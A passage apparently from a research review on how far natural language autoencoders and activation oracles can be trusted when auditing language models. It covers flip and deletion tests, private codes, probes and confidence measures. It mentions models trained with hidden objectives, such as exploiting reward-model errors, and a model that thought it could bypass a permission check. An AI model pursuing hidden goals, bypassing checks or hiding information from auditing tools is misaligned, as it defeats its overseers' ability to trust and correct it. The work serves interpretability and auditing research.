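The predictor did use what it read. For the `randomNum` case, an NLA readout included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus identify the names as the cause. Karvonen and colleagues found that such successes were offset by cases where the readouts missed the relevant point or misled the predictor. The readouts nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but both were usually visible in the transcript already, and the readouts lacked the link between them. Among claims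 where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's readouts explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison between people explaining themselves and observers guessing at their reasons. Karvonen and colleagues also applied it to published successes. They described the behaviour in four case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the replies in Russian and the rabbit rhyme, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. In every case, the cause the NLA had indicated was among a model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Whoever writes such a description already knows the answer, which may make guessing easier. Still, a readout that matches what a well-informed outsider would guess is weaker evidence than one containing something nobody would have guessed.

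They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either was using information that only it had.

These results seem to conflict with the audit of the hidden objective and with the Taboo game, where reading activations clearly helped. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how those models were trained. Narrow training leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for it. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually part of the prompt, and the activations represent many other things too.

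The test is limited because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. Many of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits often concern deception, which might be easier to find in activations. Auditors also tend to ask what a model believed, and a readout could be right about a belief without predicting what would change the behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs often imply a prediction about behaviour. Learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until someone runs the experiment.

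### Details that change with the topic

All of these tests can succeed even when parts of a readout are invented. In the rhyme experiment, the line about a white jacket appeared in both the original and edited readouts, so its contribution should largely cancel out when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. The model's switch to "mouse" therefore supports the claim about the rhyme but doesn't show whether the line about the jacket is accurate.

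A detail can change with the state and still be made up. Suppose a researcher swaps the activation from the passage about Korean court records for one from a passage about Japanese court records. The readout might replace a Korean king with a Japanese emperor. If neither ruler was in the activations, the verbalizer made up both to fit the topic. The ruler changed because the country changed, so only the country is grounded.

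To test the name, the researcher would have to give the target model two copies of the passage that differ only in which Korean king they mention. If the readouts contain the right name each time, across repeated samples, the activation must be supplying it. The verbalizer is confabulating the name if the readouts give the same famous king for both passages.

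## Can single statements be checked against the activation?

Moscovitch thinks that patients confabulate partly because they don't properly check what they retrieve from memory. An NLA appears to come with such a check. Its reconstructor turns a readout back into an activation, which researchers can compare with the original. An examiner can't do this with a patient, because there is no copy of the memory to compare with the story. If invented statements don't help rebuild the activation, researchers could use the reconstructor to test statements one by one, including statements about a model's motives that no transcript can confirm.

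### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested single claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 by deleting one claim at a time from a readout, running the shortened text through the reconstructor, and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim with some connection to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the results for single transcripts were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

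One likely reason is that a deletion removes more than the detail in question. Deleting a sentence about the Korean king Jungjong also removes the references to Korea and royalty, so if the reconstructor's error rises, the cause may be the loss of the subject rather than the name. Claims about themes are also more accurate, which may explain part of the difference between true and false claims.

A true claim can also fail to lower the error. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, and Lek and colleagues show that this leaves a blind spot. When activations and guesses all have length one, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach after reading a text $z$ is

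$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have led to that text. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. These four directions average to zero, so the best possible error is 2. A text that correctly describes the activation as horizontal rules out two of the directions, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Deleting that text would cost nothing, although it was true and informative. Real activations are unlikely to cancel out so neatly, but the example does show that a claim's effect on the error can be a poor guide to its truth.

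### Claims that recur

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many earlier readouts contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Recurrence could still come from a bias in the verbalizer, and readouts from neighbouring positions aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring activations hold much of the same information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) scored a probe against the next activation in the dataset as a control. The probe should have done no better than chance, but it did better because the next activation often came from the same document and encoded the same details.

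Suppose a verbalizer names the official annals of the Joseon dynasty in eight out of ten readouts whenever it detects Korean court records. A text will usually stay on that subject for ten tokens, so the annals will appear in about eight of those ten readouts whether or not the text cites them. Zhang and Turner's sentence about destroying Carthage was an extreme case because, after the warm start, it recurred regardless of what the activation contained.

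Researchers can look for such a bias by checking how often the same claim appears in readouts of other texts on the same subject. In the case where Opus replied in Russian, counting mentions of other foreign languages was a similar control, and it showed that the verbalizer had no general habit of bringing up languages. Comparing recurring and non-recurring claims that are equally specific would also help. Themes last longer than details and are true more often, so recurrence may indicate truth partly because it separates themes from details.

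A claim that appears only once may still be right. Bazzani and Mossing found that when a model played Taboo, readouts mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. They also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result. Readouts from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. An auditor who trusted only recurring claims would probably catch the made-up result but miss the secret word.

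### Flipping a claim

Dingeto avoids the main problem with deletion by changing a claim instead of removing it. If "Jungjong" becomes "Sejong", another Korean king, the readout still mentions Korea and royalty, and only the name is different.

Dingeto applied this flip test to the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model first picks out the specific claims in a readout. A second model, Gemma-4-12B, then rewrites the readout once for each claim, replacing that claim with a false alternative. The reconstructor produces an activation $\hat h$ from each version, and Dingeto scores its similarity to the original activation $h$ as

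$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. If $z$ is the original readout and $z_{\neg c}$ is the version with claim $c$ flipped, the drop is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is reconstruction-dependent if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold. Dingeto calls such claims "grounded", but the test shows only that the reconstructor uses the wording, not that the verbalizer got the claim from the activation.

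The readouts as a whole scored 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were reconstruction-dependent at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2 per cent at 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10). The high overall score evidently came from the gist. Paraphrasing the readouts preserved 89 per cent of the score, while masking the content words left 4 per cent.

The result depends on very small edits. Gemma's edits were valid 99 per cent of the time, but when Dingeto had a different model write them, only 68 per cent changed the target claim and nothing else. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote surrounding text, and these extra changes made the share of reconstruction-dependent claims look about seven times as large.

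Dingeto treats the 2 per cent as a lower bound because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. A control added possible topics to a readout and ranked them by the resulting score. This method identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Redundancy may also hide some dependence, because if several names in a readout all suggest Korea, the others can still guide the reconstructor when one is changed.

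Failing the flip test is weak evidence that a claim is false. In another of Dingeto's experiments, about a quarter of the claims in a random sample were true. If the proportion was similar among the 1,517 claims, at least nine out of ten true claims also failed the test.

Dingeto also tried to train the verbalizer to make more reconstruction-dependent claims. The training score went up, but a separate flip test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim in the score.

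### Private codes

A claim can also pass the flip test and be false. To study this where the facts were known exactly, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template. Each story first gives a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the person finds. Dingeto took the activation between the two parts, so it couldn't contain the activity or the discovery. One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass.

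| Word in the readout | Word in the story | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The readout scored 0.94, but the reconstructor hardly used the one true word and depended on three false ones. It depended most on "paint", although the story had not yet mentioned any activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently come to use these words as signals for something in the activation, regardless of their English meaning. Dingeto calls this a private code and found such codes in all five NLAs that had ordinary training on these stories.

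False wording can also help a reconstructor without being a private code, since a false reference to the Joseon annals still suggests Korea. To separate the two cases, Dingeto used an independent reconstructor that had never seen the NLA's readouts. For the types of claim that carried codes, the reconstruction-dependent share fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

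Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score alone can't rule out private codes. Imagine that a verbalizer swaps "forest" and "market" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before reading. More generally, let $\sigma$ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be undone. Then

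$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV},$$

so every reconstruction is the same as before, while a person who takes the text at face value now believes something false. Denamganaï points out that good reconstruction could still go with readable truth in the NLAs that training actually produces. The proof shows only that the score can't guarantee it.

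The paraphrasing and translation tests on the Claude NLAs are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or spelling. But a code that uses "market" to signal a forest might survive translation into French, because the French word for market could carry the same signal. An independent reconstructor is a better test for such codes.

### Missing from the activation or from the readout

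When a readout names the wrong king, the activation may not contain the correct name, or the verbalizer may fail to report it even though it is there. Dingeto calls the first case a storage gap and the second a readout gap.

The public Qwen NLA seems to have mainly a storage gap, meaning that the facts are missing from the activation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes on single activations scored about 6 for specific facts and 18 for the gist. When Dingeto generated five readouts and had a judge choose the most truthful, the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 per cent, which makes sense if the activation lacks the facts needed for a correct readout.

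A fact missing from one activation may still be available to the model, which can look back at earlier tokens. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the correct word was among the 50 that the model's output step ranked highest. It was there 0.6 per cent of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10 per cent of the time near the end of the model. Some details apparently become readable in later layers, but this method didn't find most of the correct words at any layer.

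Dingeto found a readout gap in a second set of template stories, about customers in a marketplace. Probes recovered some facts from the activation 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but those facts appeared correctly in the NLA's output only 15 to 26 per cent of the time.

Training may not reward a verbalizer for reporting details that add little to reconstruction, as the mathematics test suggested. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that a verbalizer may not yet have learned to report some details. Readouts kept getting better at revealing Taboo words for most of training, which fits this explanation. More training might teach a verbalizer to report those details, but it won't enable it to read a fact that isn't in the activation.

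### Making the target model readable

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the target model's layers and trains them together with the model to predict chosen facts about the text. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}},$$

where the first term measures how well the model predicts text, the second how well the classifiers find the chosen facts, and $w$ sets the balance. The model therefore has a reason to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

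On the template stories, new probes could read all the chosen facts, and new NLAs stated nearly all of them correctly, with no private codes. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from no change, but with 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20. For the 64-word version, an NLA's statements that one of the words had appeared recently were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a model without RECAP. The information needed to do better was there, since a probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80 per cent of the time.

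RECAP protects only what the developers choose in advance, so it won't expose a motive that nobody thought to list. The effect mostly disappears within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers keep the classifiers in place. A model may also store a fact without using it. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model close to the size of those that companies audit.

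### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can check a claim without the reconstructor. It takes only the activation as input, so the verbalizer's wording can't affect it. Dingeto used probes this way on the template stories, flagging a claim when a probe was more than 90 per cent confident of a different answer. On a model without RECAP, the NLA made 733 false claims about facts the story had already given. The probes flagged 27 of these and no true claims. They missed the rest mainly because the activation didn't encode the facts clearly enough for a confident answer.

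On Pythia-160M, a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time with RECAP and 82 per cent without it. Dingeto also found that someone can edit a readout to make it false with little loss in its reconstruction score, but that a probe still detects most of these falsehoods when RECAP has made the content readable.

Each probe needs its own question and labelled examples, so probes can't check every unexpected sentence an NLA might write. They also go out of date as the target model is trained further. After 1,500 more training steps, Dingeto's probes did little better than chance, although the information was still in the activations. Matching pairs of activations from before and after the extra training restored the probes without new labels.

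Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the properties beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between readouts and the features active in the same activations. They say this agreement is hard to measure precisely because readouts tend to make more specific claims than the features can support. For example, an active feature for Korean history supports a claim about the subject of the text but is little evidence of which king the text mentions.

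The features' names are also interpretations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the names come from looking for what a feature's strongest inputs have in common.

Disagreement with a sparse autoencoder can also mislead. In the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biases in reward models. An auditor who dismissed every claim without a matching feature would have dismissed the readouts that revealed the motive.

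### Example texts

The target model itself can also do some of the checking. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model that doesn't describe an activation but writes an example text meant to produce a similar one. Anyone with access to the target model can run it on the text and measure the match as

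$$s(v, x) = \max_{t}\,\cos\left(v, h_t(x)\right),$$

where $v$ is the original activation and $h_t(x)$ is the target model's activation at token $t$ of the example text $x$. The training rewards texts with a high score. Because the score comes from the target model, there is no separately trained reconstructor with which the writer could develop a private code.

For Qwen3.6-27B, one example text reached an average similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The closest match in 10 million tokens of web text scored 0.60, and NLA readouts scored between 0.64 and 0.74. (These figures leave out the part that all activations share.)

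In one test, Qwen read a sentence about someone who stops fighting a cart's crooked wheel by aisle six and lets it lead. The sentence never mentions a shop, but the example text has a woman letting her cart drift through a grocery store. This suggests the activation represented a shop. It doesn't show that every detail in the example text was in the activation, because the similarity score applies to the text as a whole. De Schamphelaere and colleagues accept that a close match doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, and that training could still find strange texts that score well.

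A researcher could adapt the method to test a single detail, such as the name of a king, by writing two versions of an example text that differ only in that detail and checking which one produces an activation closer to the original. This would be a flip test that uses the target model instead of the reconstructor.

The method doesn't always find a text that activates a given feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 sparse autoencoder features that it had not trained on. With eight texts per feature, it activated 89 per cent of them, but even with 64 texts it failed to activate 6.5 per cent. It failed on 29 per cent of features about lists and tables, compared with 0.1 per cent of those about topics.

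The texts for one feature also tend to resemble each other. When another model used these texts to describe each feature, its descriptions covered 38 per cent of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 per cent when it used web text.

When a factual prompt depended on an unstated intermediate step, at least one of eight NLA readouts named that step 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for eight example texts. The readouts were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to mention the right word.

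### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï uses 96 real conversations between users and chatbots to test whether a readout helps someone tell a true account from a similar false one. For each conversation, a language model writes a short, true account of one aspect, such as what the user asks for. It then writes up to eight false accounts by changing one or two claims, for example by turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A judge model sees the readout and the accounts, but not the conversation, and picks the account the readout supports.

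The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Some rivals might look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeats the test with a readout from a different conversation and calculates the gain as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with the wrong readout}}{1 - \text{score with the wrong readout}}.$$

The judge scored 0.615 with the right readouts and 0.563 with the wrong ones for the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, a gain of 12 per cent. The gain was about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. When the judge read the conversation instead of the readouts, the gain was almost 100 per cent.

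The readouts were much more useful when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, with the judge scoring 0.857 for Qwen. The readouts usually contain enough to identify the conversation, but not enough to determine the details of what someone said in it. On the closely matched rivals, an activation oracle's answers did no better than the NLA's readouts, with a gain of 19 per cent for Gemma.

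Lek and colleagues used a different comparison and found more specific information in readouts. They took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had a judge answer a question about one of them. Early in NLA training, the correct answer became roughly three to eleven times as probable with the readout of the right text as with the readout of the other. This doesn't contradict Denamganaï's result, because a readout can make the right answer more probable and still leave out most of the details that a lineup tests.

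Denamganaï also used the reconstructor as the judge. It turned each account into an activation and chose the account whose activation was closest to the real one. This is the most direct way to check a statement with a reconstructor, and at first it produced a gain of 18 per cent for Qwen. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, the gain fell to 2 per cent, indistinguishable from zero, so the reconstructor had mostly responded to the wording. The judge that read Qwen's readouts kept its small gain after the paraphrase.

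To test for private codes, Denamganaï had each model's reconstructor interpret the other model's readouts. Qwen's own reconstructor had no advantage in telling true accounts from rivals. Gemma's gained 12 points more than Qwen's from the same readouts, but the advantage reversed when the true accounts were paraphrases. Gemma's NLA may therefore use some private conventions, but these can't explain the poor results, since Qwen's NLA did badly without showing any sign of them.

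A lineup tests a whole readout on chosen questions, so it can't show whether each sentence is accurate. A readout full of made-up claims could pass if it contained the one relevant fact, and an accurate readout about something else could fail.

In these lineups, an auditor could tell which account is true by reading the conversation. Denamganaï therefore ran another test in which the true account depends on whether a hint changed the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and again without the hint. The judge had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it made no difference.

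A linear probe could find this information in the activation just before the answer, but the NLA's readouts never mentioned the hint. After Denamganaï removed the cases that a judge could solve by knowing the right answers, no judge gained more than 8 per cent from reading the readouts. Bazzani and Mossing suspected that activations contain little information about whether a misleading mark changed an answer. Denamganaï's result suggests that the information can be in the activation but missing from the readout, though the two tests used different models and positions.

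### What each check can establish

These checks measure different things, so a claim may pass one and fail another.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses | What researchers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or flipping a claim | The reconstructor uses the claim | Most true details; whether a useful claim is false | A reconstructor, and edits that change nothing else |
| Recurrence at neighbouring positions | The claim isn't a one-off guess | Repeated bias; facts represented at only one position | How often the claim appears in readouts of similar texts |
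| Independent reconstructor | The claim's effect doesn't depend on a private code | False claims that help through ordinary associations | A reconstructor that never saw the NLA's readouts |
| Linear probe | The activation encodes a particular fact | Anything nobody trained a probe for; facts it can't read linearly | The question and labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The activation contains a related theme | Fine details; concepts without a feature | A trained autoencoder and reliable names for its features |
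| Example texts | The target model responds to the text with a similar activation | Which details of the text matter; some features | Access to the target model's activations and a trained writer |
| Lineup | The readout helps separate a true account from close rivals | Whether each sentence is true | Accounts already known to be true or false |

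## Can a verbalizer tell when it is guessing?

All the checks on single statements need something besides the verbalizer, such as a probe, a second reconstructor or the target model. Auditing would be easier if verbalizers could flag their own guesses, but patients who confabulate often can't flag theirs. HW agreed that his four-month marriage was very strange but still believed in it, and the retired psychiatrist was sure enough of her job to walk out of therapy sessions.

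Researchers can measure a verbalizer's confidence by the confidence it states in words, by the probability it gave to each word it wrote, or by how often its answer changes when they ask the same question many times, but these measures don't always agree.

### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five measures on the Taboo game, where an oracle has to name a secret word that the target model never writes. They tested four activation oracles, built from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They used 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question, giving 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it couldn't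 be right more than one time in 20.

The simplest measure is the probability that the oracle gave to its answer. Another is agreement. The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For the third measure, the oracle answers and then rates its confidence from 0 to 100. For the fourth, the researchers also ask for a rating, but instead of using what the oracle would write, they compute the probability of each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The last measure requires a list of the 20 possible words. The researchers compute the probability of each word as the answer and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

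An auditor might want two things from these numbers. One is calibration, which means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure how far an oracle falls short, Torrielli and colleagues sort its $n$ answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

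where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The other is separation, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An oracle that is right 22 per cent of the time and always reports 22 per cent confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence can't tell anyone which answers to trust.

| Measure | Right answers | Separation | Calibration error |
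|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. The figures for agreement use the standard amount of randomness in sampling (a temperature of 1).

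The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right only 22 per cent of the time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. In one pair of samples from a model hiding the word "blue", it gave a right answer and a wrong one, both with 100 per cent confidence. Scoring confidence by agreement among samples instead gave the right answer 75 per cent and the wrong one 10 per cent.

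Torrielli and colleagues think the oracles inherited this tendency from chat models, which often express high confidence whether or not they are right. The most probable of the five labels was also "very high" on almost every sample, but its exact probability tended to be higher when the answer was right. So the oracle's output probabilities contain some information about its reliability that its written rating does not. Similarly, the Qwen oracles that answered "No" to nearly every question still gave "Yes" a higher relative probability when it was correct.

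### Rescaling and resampling

The probability of the answer separated right answers from wrong ones quite well on three of the four oracles, but it was often a poor estimate of the actual chance of being right. With labelled examples, researchers can fit a curve that converts each probability into a better estimate. Torrielli and colleagues fitted such curves on a random half of the samples, and with most types of curve the calibration error on the other half fell to about 0.03 or less. The answer probability was then about as useful as agreement, and it needs one answer instead of 20.

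However, the same procedure also gave the stated number a very low calibration error, because the curve had only fit how often the oracle was right overall. Rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

A random half of the samples also includes every secret word, whereas an auditor is looking for a secret that isn't in the labelled data. Torrielli and colleagues therefore fitted the curves on ten of the words and tested them on the other ten. For answer probability, the error stayed at about 0.13 on Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.07 to about 0.10 on Gemma-2-9B. Some words are much easier to read than others, so a curve fitted on easy words will overestimate how often the oracle is right about hard ones. With agreement, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83 per cent of the time and "rock" 12 per cent.

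Agreement needs less labelled data. Its main setting is the temperature, which controls how random the samples are. If the temperature is too low, all 20 samples repeat the same word whether or not it is right. Five labelled words were enough to choose a good temperature.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* uses agreement between an oracle's samples to filter its answers in the same game. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent of the answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. The filter discarded about three in five of the right answers.

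Agreement works well here partly because at least 98 per cent of the wrong answers in Torrielli and colleagues' main free-text test named none of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. Agreement would not expose a verbalizer that wrongly named the same famous Korean chronicle every time.

Torrielli and colleagues also tried a measure that comes closer to testing whether an answer is grounded. They added the activation to the oracle's residual stream at five strengths and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Stability separated right from wrong answers moderately well on three oracles (0.68 to 0.76) but not at all on Gemma-2-9B.

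### Choosing from a list

Scoring the listed words improved the answers as well as the confidence, and accuracy more than doubled on the two weakest oracles. In free text, a generic word such as "secret" takes probability away from the right answer, which the list prevents. When a wrong free-text answer named none of the 20 words, scoring the list found the secret word in 32 to 48 per cent of cases. Even when none of the 20 samples had named the secret word, scoring the list found it about a quarter of the time. An oracle's failure to name something is therefore weak evidence that the oracle couldn't read it.

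An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually can't write such a list. In the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant, the auditor would have had to think of "exploits known errors in reward models" beforehand, which is much of the work of the audit. A list without the right answer could also mislead, because the method always picks one of the candidates and their probabilities add up to 1 even when all of them are wrong.

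Some audit questions have only a few possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle that was asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". The experimenters directly compared the oracle's probabilities for the two words. They also asked the question with the words swapped and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option it read last. This scoring suits an auditor who already has a specific suspicion.

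When no list or labelled examples are available, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide which answers to check by hand first. For this, separating right answers from wrong ones matters more than calibration, and both agreement and answer probability did so better than chance on every oracle. But all four oracles shared a training recipe, and the task had one-word answers. It isn't clear how well these measures would work on a paragraph about a model's motives, where samples can agree on the theme and differ in every detail.

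An auditor may also want to know how confident the target model is, as distinct from how confident the oracle is in its own answer. *Activation Oracles* includes one informal test. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. An oracle read the model's activations from the description and judged whether the model was confident in each statement. It flagged three statements as low-confidence, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own description worked about as well.

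### Did I say that, or did you?

The stated number does not measure whether an answer is right. A verbalizer might still be able to identify where an answer came from, which is closer to what human reality-monitoring tasks test. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave such a task to six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

The task used pairs of related words. For some pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For others, it received only the first and had to generate the second. It then had to classify the second word as given or self-generated and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The pairs came from word lists like those of Deese, Roediger and McDermott, and an earlier study had used them with people.

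In the first experiment, the model judged each pair immediately. All six models correctly identified every word they had generated, but they only had to refer back to the word, which was still in the context. They did worse on words they had been given, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell to 48 per cent in one condition. Some of these errors began when a model failed to copy the given word, which happened 63 per cent of the time when Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in a single reply. If a model has replaced the user's word with one of its own, the question about the word's source no longer has a clear answer.

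In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. The advantage reversed, and they correctly identified the source of 66 per cent of the supplied words but only 48 per cent of their own. Ranjan and colleagues compare the delay to the gap between study and test in human experiments, but the comparison is loose because a model's earlier turns normally remain in its input. The researchers also kept the software's default limit on input length, which may have cut some early pairs from the input.

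In half of the runs, the models received feedback after each response. To see what the feedback changed, we can count "it came from outside" as "yes" and apply the signal detection formulas to the average scores.

| | Supplied words right | Own words right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without feedback, the models attributed words to the user too often. Feedback removed that bias but did not, on average, make them better at telling the two sources apart, because they correctly identified more of their own words but fewer of the supplied ones.

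Ranjan and colleagues think feedback did more than shift the criterion, and for individual models they seem to be right. Without feedback, most models had a sensitivity near zero, but Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.0 on the shorter lists, and feedback raised this to 2.3. Gemma 3 12B went to −0.95, which means it gave the wrong one of the two answers more often than the right one. Its answers apparently reflected some information about the source, but with the two options swapped.

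After the delay, confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Feedback on the shorter lists made Llama 3.3 70B better at judging sources, but its confidence scored only 0.34 at separating right answers from wrong ones, meaning that it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Similarly, participants in the earlier human study were as certain when they misjudged the source of a word they had imagined as when they judged it correctly.

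This experiment tested language models on their own conversations, not verbalizers on activations. A verbalizer would have to judge whether a word came from the activation it received or from its own weights, which no one can check in a transcript, so we can't use these results to predict how well a verbalizer would do. But if models make mistakes about words that they or a user wrote a few turns earlier, a verbalizer's statement that it "read" something in an activation is weak evidence without a test.

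Models can also act on such mistakes. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that wrote notes about why they had failed household tasks in a simulated home, then used the notes on later attempts. In the 16 tasks where an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo kept repeating itself, none of its 121 notes mentioned the object it was supposed to find.

### Rewarding true claims

Developers can train a verbalizer to make fewer false claims instead of asking it which claims are guesses. Bazzani and Mossing first did this throughout NLA training, using a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. False claims became rarer, apparently because the readouts contained less information. For the announcement about Korean classes and Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, while the judge-trained NLA wrote of a "likely university setting involving students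 or program involvement". It described a post about indie music as a "music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements".

In the version of the reward described in detail, Claude Opus 4.8 scores each readout from 1 to 9, using the text and four possible continuations that the target model wrote. It is told to give almost no credit for vague statements that are true but say almost nothing. It is also told to penalize false details heavily, and to score a short readout with no errors above a more detailed one with some.

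A verbalizer that can't read details well has a good reason to leave them out under such rules. Suppose a correct name gains $g$ points, a wrong one loses $l$, and the verbalizer's best guess is right with probability $p$. Naming someone pays on average only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If a right guess gains as much as a wrong one loses, guessing helps only when the guess is right more than half the time. Even in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, only 28 per cent of claims about entities were true. Unless the verbalizer can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones, it scores higher on average by writing "a university" than by naming a specific one.

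Bazzani and Mossing then applied the judge's reward for only 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The only meaningful decline in the tests was the loss of sensitivity to injected concepts. In the Taboo test, for example, a judge tries to guess the secret word from the readout, so the score would have dropped if the readouts had become too vague to reveal it. The short phase therefore seems to have removed more invented detail than accurate information.

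This training may have done little to improve claims about the target model's thoughts, because the judge can't check them and is instructed to neither reward nor penalize them. The training directly encourages the verbalizer to be careful with claims about universities, but not with claims about motives.

### Training on preferences

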